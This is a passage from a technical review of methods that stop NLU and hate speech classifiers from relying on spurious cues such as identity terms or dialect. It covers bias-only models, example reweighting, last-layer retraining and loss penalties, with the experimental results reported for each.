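Networks tend to learn easy cues first, as Hall and colleagues observed with images, so a partly trained network can serve as the bias-only model. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) tested this by adding a number that usually matched the label to 30% of the MultiNLI training pairs. Early in training, BERT got nearly every test pair right when the number matched the label and nearly every pair wrong when it did not.

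For real cues, they trained a copy of BERT with three passes over 2,000 of the 392,000 training pairs. The repetition made the copy's predictions confident, which separates high values of $p_b$ from low ones more clearly. Using the copy in a product of experts raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, about as much as using a hand-built model of word overlap. But accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, probably because the copy had learned several cues and so reduced the influence of more examples.

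Utama and colleagues gradually flattened the predictions of the cue-reliant copy during training, which restored some weight to the examples it could solve from the cues. This recovered 1.2 points on MultiNLI but lost 1.7 points on HANS. In a similar experiment on the Quora questions, they flattened the predictions completely by the end of training, and the improvement on PAWS disappeared because the network had learned the cue from the last examples it saw.

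*Learning from others' mistakes* limits the size of the bias-only model instead of its data. The model was TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, and it was trained on all of MultiNLI. The researchers examined 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence and found that it had learned the two best-known cues without being told about them. In 43% of the pairs, it had predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted "entailment" for a pair with high word overlap.

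With TinyBERT as the bias-only model in a product of experts, BERT's accuracy on the HANS pairs where the hypothesis does not follow rose from 26.7% to 56.4%. Its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the other HANS pairs and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. A bias-only model with 41 million parameters was capable enough to solve many examples by legitimate means, so the main model learned mostly from the bias-only model's mistakes. The main model then scored 97% on the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow, but 3% on the other pairs and 28% on MultiNLI. Developers therefore have to choose how weak the bias-only model should be, and they cannot determine this by testing on ordinary data alone.

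### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, set the weights using a model's errors instead of its probabilities. They train a network in the ordinary way, stop early, and collect every training example it misclassifies. They then train a second network from scratch, with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times.

| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
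|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Ordinary | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| | Just Train Twice | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| | Group DRO | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| | Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| | Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The method nearly matched Group DRO on CivilComments without using group labels for the training data. This may be weak evidence about how the method handles identity terms, because Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments alone does about as well on that dataset.

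They also used group labels in the validation data to choose when to stop the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds photographs fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Updating the list of misclassified examples every ten passes through the data, instead of keeping it fixed, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1%.

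### Hard texts and wrong labels

An example can have a low $p_b$ without being a counterexample. The harmless sentence "I am a gay man" gets a low $p_b$ because the cue points to the wrong label. A sarcastic insult may get one because it is hard to recognise, and a plain insult gets one if an annotator marked it non-toxic by mistake. All three receive extra influence, but only the first is certain to help.

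Liu and colleagues used group labels to check which groups the first network's errors came from. On CivilComments the network misclassified 96.9% of the worst group, but that group made up only 7.8% of all errors. On MultiNLI the worst group made up 2.2% of errors. Some of the other errors came from groups whose accuracy also needed improving, so these figures do not measure how many of the misclassified examples were mislabelled or merely hard.

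Even a few wrong labels can matter. Suppose a collection of 10,000 comments contains 100 counterexamples and 200 mislabelled comments, and the first network misclassifies 90 of the counterexamples, 190 of the mislabelled comments and 400 others that are hard to classify. Counting each error five times raises the counterexamples' share of the total weight from 1% to 3.6%, but it also raises the mislabelled comments' share from 2% to 7.5%.

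These methods reduce the influence of labelling mistakes that follow the cue, but increase the influence of random ones. If annotators wrongly mark harmless AAE-aligned tweets as offensive, a bias-only model that relies on dialect will predict those labels, and the methods will reduce the tweets' influence. Correctly labelled harmless tweets in the dialect will gain influence. The methods can therefore help with labelling bias of the kind Sap and colleagues studied, provided enough of the labels are right.

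### Grouping examples by their representations

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for counterexamples using a trained network's representations of its inputs, which are lists of numbers. They average the representations for each label. An example is a candidate counterexample if its representation is closer to another label's average than to its own label's average.

This step alone would also pick out mislabelled texts. The next steps filter the candidates:

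1. For each label, the researchers average the candidates and the remaining examples separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages. The majority no longer dominates this midpoint, so the cue should largely cancel out.
2. They learn a simple rescaling of the network's features that moves examples towards the midpoint for their label. Features that carry the cue should shrink.
3. They keep a candidate only if it now lies closer to its own label's midpoint than to any other, and train a new final layer on equal numbers of kept candidates and majority examples.

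A real counterexample should pass the last check because its other features fit its label, while a plain insult marked non-toxic should fail because it still looks like an insult without the cue. The experiments did not vary the number of wrong labels, so they do not show how reliably the check removes them.

Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 57.1% to 79.5%, while average accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.2%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.1% and average accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.4%. The CivilComments result is about ten points above Group DRO. Such a large lead over a method that uses group labels needs replication. The result is also above the 68.7% that Li and colleagues list for automatic feature reweighting, which the next section covers. On MultiNLI, Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy.

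The method depends on the cue being strong. In the researchers' mathematical model, the first grouping is correct only if $(2\rho-1)^2B^4 > 1$, where $\rho$ is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label and $B$ is the strength of the cue in the representation relative to the legitimate feature. $B$ has to exceed 1.12 if the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 2.24 if it agrees 60% of the time. The researchers also assume that the legitimate feature always matches the label, so their model excludes mislabeled examples.

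### Separate scores for the cue and the content

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give every example two difficulty scores. They first train a network that relies on the cue, and strengthen that reliance after each pass by giving more weight to the examples with the lowest loss. They then train a second network in a product of experts with the first, so that it learns mainly from the content. An example's scores are its average losses in the two networks over training. Average loss is a substitute for memorisation, which takes more computation to measure. Memorisation is the extent to which a network can fit an example only by having trained on that example.

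In principle, two scores can separate cases that a single score confuses:

| Example | Loss in the cue network | Loss in the content network |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, cue agrees with the label | Low | Low |
| Counterexample with clear content | High | Low |
| Hard, cue agrees with the label | Low | High |
| Wrong label that goes against the cue | High | High |

A counterexample with difficult content would also have two high scores, so some confusion would remain.

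Fazla and Hashemi use the scores to choose a small training set. They group the examples by their loss in the cue network and draw at random from the high-loss group first. If the set is not yet full, they add examples from the low-loss group, using the content score to control how difficult those examples are. Ordinary training on 10% of Waterbirds chosen this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced training on all the images. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

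The procedure does not check the content score in the high-loss group, where wrong labels would do the most damage. A mislabelled image that contradicts the cue falls in this group, and a random draw is as likely to select it as a real counterexample. Checking the content score there too could exclude such images, but it might also exclude difficult counterexamples. The main experiments also used only images, and a bird is easier to separate from its background than a tweet's content is from its dialect.

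## When weights fail to change what a network learns

BERT has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the Davidson collection has tweets. A network that large can usually fit every training example, even the mislabelled ones. Researchers call such a model overparameterised. Example weights matter only while a model has to fit some examples at the expense of others, so they may lose their effect on a network that can fit them all. This happened to Group DRO's weights on MultiNLI after long training.

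### Two comments on a plane

Suppose a classifier describes each comment with two numbers, so that comments are points on a plane, and separates toxic from harmless ones with a straight line. The training data consist of one harmless and one toxic comment, two units apart, and the harmless one has a weight of 9. The log-odds of toxicity are zero on the line and change by $a$ for each unit of distance from it. Unless $a$ is small, the weighted loss is lowest when the line lies about

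$$\frac{\ln 9}{2a} \approx \frac{1.1}{a}$$

units from the midpoint, on the toxic comment's side. The weight has given the harmless comment more room.

As training continues, the line drifts back toward the midpoint because $a$ keeps growing. Once both comments are on the correct side, raising $a$ makes both predictions more confident and lowers the cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. The line is 0.22 units from the midpoint when $a$ is 5, 0.11 when $a$ is 10, and 0.02 when $a$ is 50. The drift is slow because $a$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so doubling $a$ requires roughly squaring that number.

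With more comments, the line ends up at the max-margin boundary, where the distance to the nearest comment on either side is as large as possible. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights cannot move this boundary. A weight of 9 is equivalent to nine copies of a comment, and all nine lie on the same spot, so the widest gap stays in the same place.

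### How quickly the effect fades

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) first trained classifiers on two separable clouds of 512 points each. The decision boundaries for different weights started far apart but approached the same max-margin line over 10,000 passes through the data.

They then trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, that number had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not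 quite comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, which removes some of the random variation. Still, large changes in the weights seem to have affected the final labels little more than changing the random starting point did.

Byrd and Lipton's experiment with BERT is the most relevant to hate speech classifiers. They trained it to decide whether two sentences had the same meaning, and the effect of the class weights again faded. But with the more extreme weights, the predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Mozafari and colleagues stopped after three, when weights can still have a considerable effect. Byrd and Lipton also weighted whole classes, so they did not test whether the effect of extra weight on counterexamples fades at the same rate.

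Recent theory explains the early effect. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40 and the common digits from the rare ones by step 150. It began to separate the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, the network improved on all three distinctions by about step 70.

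In their simplified mathematical model, if some classes are $R$ times as common as others, a model trained without weights learns to tell the common classes apart about $\sqrt{R}$ times sooner than the rare ones. Giving the rare classes $\sqrt{R}$ times the weight makes the learning times equal. For the digits, that weight is about 3.2, much less than the 10 needed to equalise the classes' total weight. The model ends up fitting the labels in the same way with or without weights.

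### The proofs and their conditions

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a formal account of Byrd and Lipton's observations. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, as in Group DRO.

Zhai and colleagues' simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the label. Every training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only how much of each input it adds. With three parameters and two examples, for instance, training can move the parameters only within a plane, and only one point on that plane fits both examples exactly. If the training error goes to zero, the parameters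 must end at that point, regardless of the weights. They confirmed this with six handwritten digits and a model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

The proof for neural networks has stricter conditions. The network must be extremely wide, so that it behaves almost like a linear model throughout training. Training must continue for a very long time, and each example's weight must settle at a value above zero. For the classification loss normally used with BERT, the proof covers linear models but covers wide networks only when training also penalises changes to the parameters.

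Fine-tuning BERT for a few passes does not meet these conditions, so the paper's title is broader than its theorems. Group DRO and Just Train Twice, for example, clearly helped on CivilComments. Zhai and colleagues accept that weights can help when training stops early, but they argue that early stopping is not a general solution, because even with it, reweighting methods did not clearly beat ordinary training on several realistic benchmarks.

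*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), which concerns models that choose treatments for patients, proves a related result for a class of nonlinear networks. Positive weights don't change the max-margin problem for these networks either. But if several solutions have equally wide margins, the weights may influence which one training reaches.

### Memorising the counterexamples

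Losing the effect of the weights does harm when the trained classifier relies on the spurious cue. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that large networks often do. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue is gender, because few of the blond people are men. They gave every group the same total weight and varied the width of the network.

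When trained with weights, the narrowest network could not fit all the training photographs, and its error on the worst group of test photographs was 25.6%. In wider networks, training error fell to zero and average test error also fell, but worst-group test error rose above 60%. The wide networks fit the training photographs of blond men without learning anything that helped with new ones. Without weights, worst-group error was high at every size.

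Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a network has to memorise. Suppose that 10,000 comments include 100 counterexamples, and that 5% of all comments are too unclear to label correctly from their content. A network that relies on the cue has to memorise only the 100 counterexamples, while one that relies on content has to memorise the 500 unclear comments. Memorising more examples requires larger parameters. The max-margin solution is also the one that separates the training data with the smallest parameters, so training tends towards the cue.

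| Training data | Comments | To memorise, relying on the cue | To memorise, relying on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments, weighted or not | 10,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Equal numbers with and against the cue | 200 | 100 | 10 |

Weights do not change either count, but dropping comments does. In the second row, relying on content requires much less memorising than relying on the cue.

In simulations, larger models did worse than small ones only when the cue was a clearer signal than the content and most examples followed the cue. When half of the examples went against the cue, large models had lower worst-group error than small ones.

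### Making the weights last

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the effect of the weights fades. Another is to penalize large parameters strongly. In the two-comment example, a penalty that kept $a$ from growing beyond 5 would leave the line permanently 0.22 units from the midpoint. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty preserved some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not, presumably because it does not stop the parameters from growing.

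For the weights to matter, the penalty has to be strong enough that the network no longer fits the training data closely. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the training error of their wide networks with squared loss can still fall below $\epsilon$, the outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, an apparently unrelated setting that there is no principled way to choose.

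Weight decay shrinks a network's parameters slightly at each training step, and developers still choose its strength by experiment. Fodeh and colleagues treat it as part of their version of Group DRO, which trains large language models. They recommend values between 0.05 and 0.15, often toward the higher end when there are many groups or the groups are small. They also advise waiting until at least the second pass through the data to start using group weights. This seems to conflict with Zhao and Thrampoulidis, who found that weights help early in training. But Zhao and Thrampoulidis based their weights on class frequencies, which are known from the start. Fodeh and colleagues base theirs on losses, which are unreliable until the model has learned something.

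Dropping examples avoids the problem because it changes which examples the network has to fit. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the photographs, with equal numbers in each group. A large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted network, and their average errors were about the same. But *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for testing classifiers on data from changing sources, cites later work in which dropping and weighting were both competitive on common benchmarks. Dropping may also leave too little data when counterexamples are very scarce, as when Han and colleagues' strictest balancing left 5,000 biographies.

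### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of cross-entropy. Let $z$ be the log-odds that the classifier gives to the correct label. When $z$ is large, the loss is close to $e^{-z}$, and

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as lowering $z$ by 2.2. That is a large change when $z$ is 3 and a negligible one when $z$ is 100. If the loss instead falls like $1/z$, a weight of 9 has the same effect as dividing $z$ by 9, which matters however large $z$ becomes. Their loss has this form beyond a threshold $\beta$:

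$$\ell(z) = \frac{1}{[z-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}}, \qquad z \ge \beta$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how fast the loss falls. In the two-comment example with $\alpha = 1$, the line settles about 0.35 units from the midpoint. The harmless comment is then about 2.1 times (the cube root of 9) as far from the line as the toxic one. Larger weights may therefore be necessary with this loss. In a simplified model where one class is $\tau$ times as common as the other, Wang and colleagues prove that a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the rarer class gives a low error on balanced test data.

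The experiments used image networks trained until they fitted every training example. Weights had little effect with cross-entropy but improved test accuracy with the new loss, which beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points. Stopping training early improved results with both losses and narrowed the difference between them. None of the experiments used text. A developer who fine-tunes BERT for three passes through the data may have little to gain from a loss designed for much longer training.

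### Refitting only the last layer

All of these remedies train the whole network. Last-layer retraining instead keeps the network's features fixed and refits only the final linear layer, using data held out from the original training. For a BERT classifier with two labels, that layer has about 1,500 parameters, compared with 110 million in the whole network. A layer this small usually cannot fit thousands of held-out comments perfectly, so fitting some better means fitting others worse, and the weights again affect what it learns. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how best to choose weights in this setting.

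Refitting the last layer can help only if the fixed features contain the right information. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a cue to the type of bird. They trained networks on images with different degrees of correlation between background and bird type, then tested them on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

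| Training images whose background suits the bird | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row was trained without counterexamples and did badly when the background was misleading. Yet it recognised birds almost as well as the other networks when the background was removed. It had learned features for birds, but the background overrode them.

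These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which may be where the bird features came from. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of images. The top image was an easy digit that served as the cue, and the bottom image determined the label. When the two always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top image and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A linear classifier fitted to their features could still identify the bottom image accurately if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit. When 1% of the training pairs were counterexamples, the classifier could identify all three kinds of bottom image.

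Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, refits the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. They report that it matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks with a small fraction of the computation. Refitting on the original training data worked less well.

### Automatic feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting needs group labels for the held-out data. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) use the trained network's mistakes instead of these labels.

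1. They train a network in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data.
2. They run it on the other 20% and record the probability $\hat p_i$ that it gives to each example's correct label.
3. They refit the last layer on that 20%, giving each example a weight proportional to $\beta_{y_i} e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$. The factor $\beta_{y_i}$ is 1 divided by the number of examples with the same label, so that rare labels are not neglected. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

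With $\gamma = 4$, an example whose correct label got a probability of 0.20 counts about 20 times ($e^{4 \times 0.75}$) as much as one with the same label and a probability of 0.95. No example can count more than about 55 times as much as another with the same label, which limits the damage from a single wrong label. With $\gamma = 0$, the weights only balance the labels.

The split is essential because, after long training, the network gives nearly every example in the first 80% a probability close to 1, so weights computed there would be almost equal. Just Train Twice avoids this by stopping its first network early, while Qiu and colleagues can use a fully trained one. On Waterbirds, where the two smallest groups make up 5% of the training images, setting $\gamma = 4.4$ gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight. Qiu and colleagues still used group labels in the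 validation data to choose their settings.

### Why retraining helps

Earlier researchers had reported that refitting the last layer seemed to raise worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues looked for the reason in December 2025. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI, for which the network was BERT.

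The initial hypothesis had two parts. The first relied on neural collapse, in which long training makes the features of all examples with the same label nearly identical. These shared features would mostly reflect the largest groups, and the last layer would learn from them. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so refitting the last layer on them could correct it. The second part was that refitting would lead to the max-margin boundary, which in some settings treats groups more equally.

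The results supported neither part. The features did not collapse on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The refitted layer was still far from the max-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps, as the slow drift in the two-comment example would suggest. A group's margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly. On CivilComments, the correlation was between -0.14 and 0.06, depending on the group.

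Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. For comparison, they trained whole networks in the ordinary way on both sets combined. Refitting clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced.

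On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after refitting closely followed that of ordinary training, with correlations of at least 0.995. The correlations ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 on Waterbirds, 0.74 to 0.87 on MultiNLI, and 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA. The experiment used only five ratios, so a high correlation is weaker evidence than it would be with more. Stronger evidence comes from CivilComments, where refitting at a given ratio gave almost the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio.

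The same explanation applies to the usual versions of these datasets. Without balancing, refitting either made no clear difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. In this account, automatic feature reweighting succeeds because its weights indirectly balance the groups. Some earlier gains came from starting with a poor network, which had been trained on repeated examples from the rarer class. That repetition can itself lower worst-group accuracy.

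When Hill and colleagues trained whole networks with the groups balanced by weights or repeated examples, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting a linear layer on fixed features is more stable, and on CelebA it recovered the worst-group accuracy that a network had lost when trained with class weights.

### Features or their use

For CivilComments, these results suggest that much of the problem is how the last layer uses the features. If unbalanced training had left BERT without the features needed to recognise harmless comments about identities, refitting 1,500 parameters could not have matched training the whole network on better balanced data. Better features might still make both methods more accurate. Hill and colleagues also note that no good theory explains how ordinary training learns the useful features alongside the cue.

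Dialects may be harder to handle than identity words, and none of the four benchmarks contains dialect groups. BERT's pretraining on Wikipedia and books probably included little African American English. If BERT produces nearly identical features for a friendly and an insulting use of the same word in that dialect, no set of weights on the last layer can separate them. The network would then need more text in the dialect, or training that changes its features.

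## Penalties that discourage a model from using the cues

Example weights change how much each text counts in training, which reduces the classifier's reliance on a cue only indirectly. To penalise that reliance directly, developers measure how strongly the network uses the cue and add that measurement to the loss, so training has to reduce both the errors and the reliance. Confidence regularisation instead changes the target labels.

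### Penalising listed words

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They then ran it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention groups such as Muslims. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, but BERT flagged 22% of them.

Their penalty requires a list of words. They took 25 identity terms from the strongest evidence for hate in a simple word-counting classifier. Let $s(x)$ be the network's score for "hate" minus its score for "non-hate", so that it flags texts with a positive $s(x)$. The importance of a word $w$ is

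$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\,]$$

Here $x \setminus w$ is the text with $w$ masked, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the neighbouring words. The loss for one text becomes

$$L = L' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

where $L'$ is the ordinary loss, $S$ is the list and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

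Take the sentence "I hate all gay people", correctly labelled as hate, with made-up scores for three versions of it:

| Version with new neighbours | Score | Score with "gay" masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate most gay films" | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "I hate these gay bars" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| "I hate your gay jokes" | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The importance of "gay" is the average difference, 2.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.5² = 0.625. If the original sentence scores 4.0, its ordinary loss is 0.018, and the total loss is 0.643. If training then cuts the importance to 0.5 and the sentence's score drops to 2.0, the ordinary loss rises to 0.127, but the penalty falls to 0.025, so the total is 0.152. The classifier still flags the sentence, mostly because of "hate". If the score of "I am a gay man" also drops by two points, from 1 to −1, the classifier stops flagging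 it, even though training never used a harmless sentence with the word.

Kennedy and colleagues also tried deleting the listed terms from every text. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated most of the experiment in *Reproducibility Report*.

| Training on Gab posts | F1 | Articles flagged | F1, repeat | Articles flagged, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 22.2% | 60.1% | 29.5% |
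| Terms deleted | 63.4% | 10.2% | 57.8% | 15.7% |
| Penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.5% | 16.8% | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.7% | 9.9% | – | – |

The stronger penalty more than halved the false positives and lowered F1 by about one point, which is less than the typical difference between training runs. Deleting the terms reduced false positives equally well, but the network missed more hate speech. With a version of the penalty that masked the word without replacing its neighbours, the network flagged 10.6% of the articles and had an F1 of 64.1%. This version may have discouraged the network from using identity terms even in combination with the words around them.

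When Purohit and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found the same pattern on Gab, with lower scores. They did not confirm the result on a second collection, sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. For that collection, Kennedy and colleagues had found that the penalty cut the share of flagged articles from 7.7% to 4.6%, but in the repeat the share rose from 8.1% to 9.1%.

### Doing without a list

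A penalty that relies on a word list protects only the words on that list. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) applied Kennedy and colleagues' penalty to 4,000 English tweets labelled for misogyny, then removed "woman" and "women" from the list. F1 on held-out tweets fell from 60.5% to 43.7%. Ordinary BERT scored 70.2%, so the penalty lowered F1 on these data even with the full list.

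Their own method penalises narrow attention. Each layer of BERT represents every word as a mixture of all the words in the text, and the attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share that word $j$ contributes to word $i$. The entropy of the weights for word $i$, $-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$, is low when one word supplies most of the mixture and high when many contribute equally. The method averages the entropy over the words in each layer, adds up these averages across layers, and subtracts a multiple of the total from the loss. Training therefore favours representations that draw on more of the text. Developers don't need a list of terms, group labels or data from the domain where they will use the classifier.

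The table compares the two penalties on three sets of tweets. The AUC here measures how well the classifier separates hateful artificial sentences from harmless ones that mention a particular identity, so a low value means that the classifier tends to score harmless mentions as hateful.

| Tweets | Training | F1 for hate, held-out tweets | AUC, harmless mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | Ordinary | 70.2% | 0.666 |
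| | Listed terms | 60.5% | 0.766 |
| | Attention | 70.8% | 0.752 |
| Misogyny, Italian | Ordinary | 83.6% | 0.475 |
| | Listed terms, translated | 81.7% | 0.459 |
| | Attention | 84.7% | 0.487 |
| Several targets, English | Ordinary | 70.1% | 0.671 |
| | Listed terms | 86.2% | 0.556 |
| | Attention | 91.9% | 0.713 |

The attention penalty has its clearest support on the first dataset, where it improved the AUC without lowering F1. In Italian, every classifier did slightly worse than chance on the artificial sentences. The large gain in F1 on the third dataset is misleading, because 88% of its tweets are hateful and flagging every tweet would score about 94%. On the artificial sentences, half of which are harmless, the attention penalty gave an F1 for hate of 67.5%, barely above the 66.7% from flagging everything. The classifier ranked sentences better but probably still flagged most of the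 harmless ones.

The penalty is also indirect. A network can spread its attention widely and still base its decision on one word.

Human explanations can also replace the list. In some datasets, annotators mark the words that justify each label, and a penalty pushes the network to rely on those words. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that such penalties barely change in-domain results but can produce large gains on other data, based on tests across two tasks and six datasets. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small gain for hate speech. Performance rose by 0.47% on HatEval, a set of tweets about immigrants and women, while accuracy fell by 0.8% on HateXplain, the training collection.

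### Choosing the penalised words for a new collection

Identity terms are only some of the words that mislead a classifier on new data. One trained on older tweets flagged "Genocide is never ok". Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, let the classifier's mistakes on the new collection determine which words to penalise. They need about 1,000 labelled texts from that collection, and repeat these steps after each pass through the training data:

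1. They run the classifier on the labelled texts and measure how much each word contributed to each prediction.
2. They pick out words that contributed strongly to false alarms but not to correct detections. They do the same for words that contributed to missed hate speech but not to correctly passed texts.
3. They keep a word only if it is also among the 500 strongest clues to the predicted label in the training data.
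4. During the next pass, they add the squared importance of the remaining words to the loss.

They used HatEval, the Waseem tweets that were still available (most of them sexist or harmless), and Dynamic, a collection that annotators wrote partly to fool classifiers. The table shows macro F1, averaged over five runs, when importance is measured by integrated gradients. This method adds up how sensitive the prediction is to a word as its input changes from blank to its actual value. The fixed list contains identity terms from Kennedy and colleagues and from an earlier study.

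| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary | Fixed list | Refined words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval → Dynamic | 53.2% | 55.7% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Dynamic → HatEval | 63.3% | 63.5% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| HatEval → Waseem | 67.5% | 69.7% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| Waseem → HatEval | 52.6% | 51.7% | 53.8% | 52.6% |
| Dynamic → Waseem | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 61.4% |
| Waseem → Dynamic | 46.7% | 44.6% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
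| Average | 57.3% | 57.6% | 58.9% | 59.0% |

Refining the words improved all six results over ordinary training, and three of the improvements were statistically significant. The advantage over a fixed list depends on how importance is measured. With an attention-based measure, the fixed list averaged 58.8% and the refined words 58.7%. Kennedy and colleagues' original penalty averaged 56.0% at best, below ordinary training.

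These gains are small compared with what the classifiers lose on new data. BERT scored 85.1% on Dynamic when trained on Dynamic, but 46.7% when trained on Waseem. Refining the penalised words recovered one point of that difference, and adding the fixed list recovered nearly four more. Further pretraining on unlabelled text from the new collection raised the average to 58.1% without a penalty and to 59.8% with the refined words, or 60.8% with a third measure of importance.

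Macro F1 on the original collection fell from 71.3% to 69.4% on average. Most of the loss was on HatEval, where macro F1 fell from 43.3% to 40.5% or 37.7%, depending on the target. Integrated gradients made each pass through the data take 7 to 15 times as long. Bose and colleagues do not report false positives separately. They also do not compare their method with training directly on the labelled texts from the new collection, though such training might have helped more. The words they penalise include "refugee" and "africans", but also "idiots" and "vile", which are often real evidence of abuse.

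### Hiding the dialect

A dialect involves too many spellings and constructions for a word list. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead tried to remove it from the network's representation of a tweet. They used adversarial training, which pits two parts of a network against each other. An encoder turns the tweet into numbers, a classifier uses those numbers to predict the label, and an adversary uses them to guess whether the tweet is in AAE. After ordinary training, the researchers alternate between improving the adversary and adjusting the other two parts to minimise

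$$\alpha\,L(\text{classifier}, \text{label}) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\text{adversary}, 0.5)$$

The second term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being in AAE. They set $\alpha$ to 0.05. Training requires a dialect label for every tweet, which they estimated with the statistical model Sap and colleagues had used, but the finished classifier needs only the text.

They trained small networks without BERT's pretraining on the Founta and Davidson collections. They measured false positives on held-out AAE-aligned tweets and on 20,000 other tweets associated with African American users, which they assumed were harmless.

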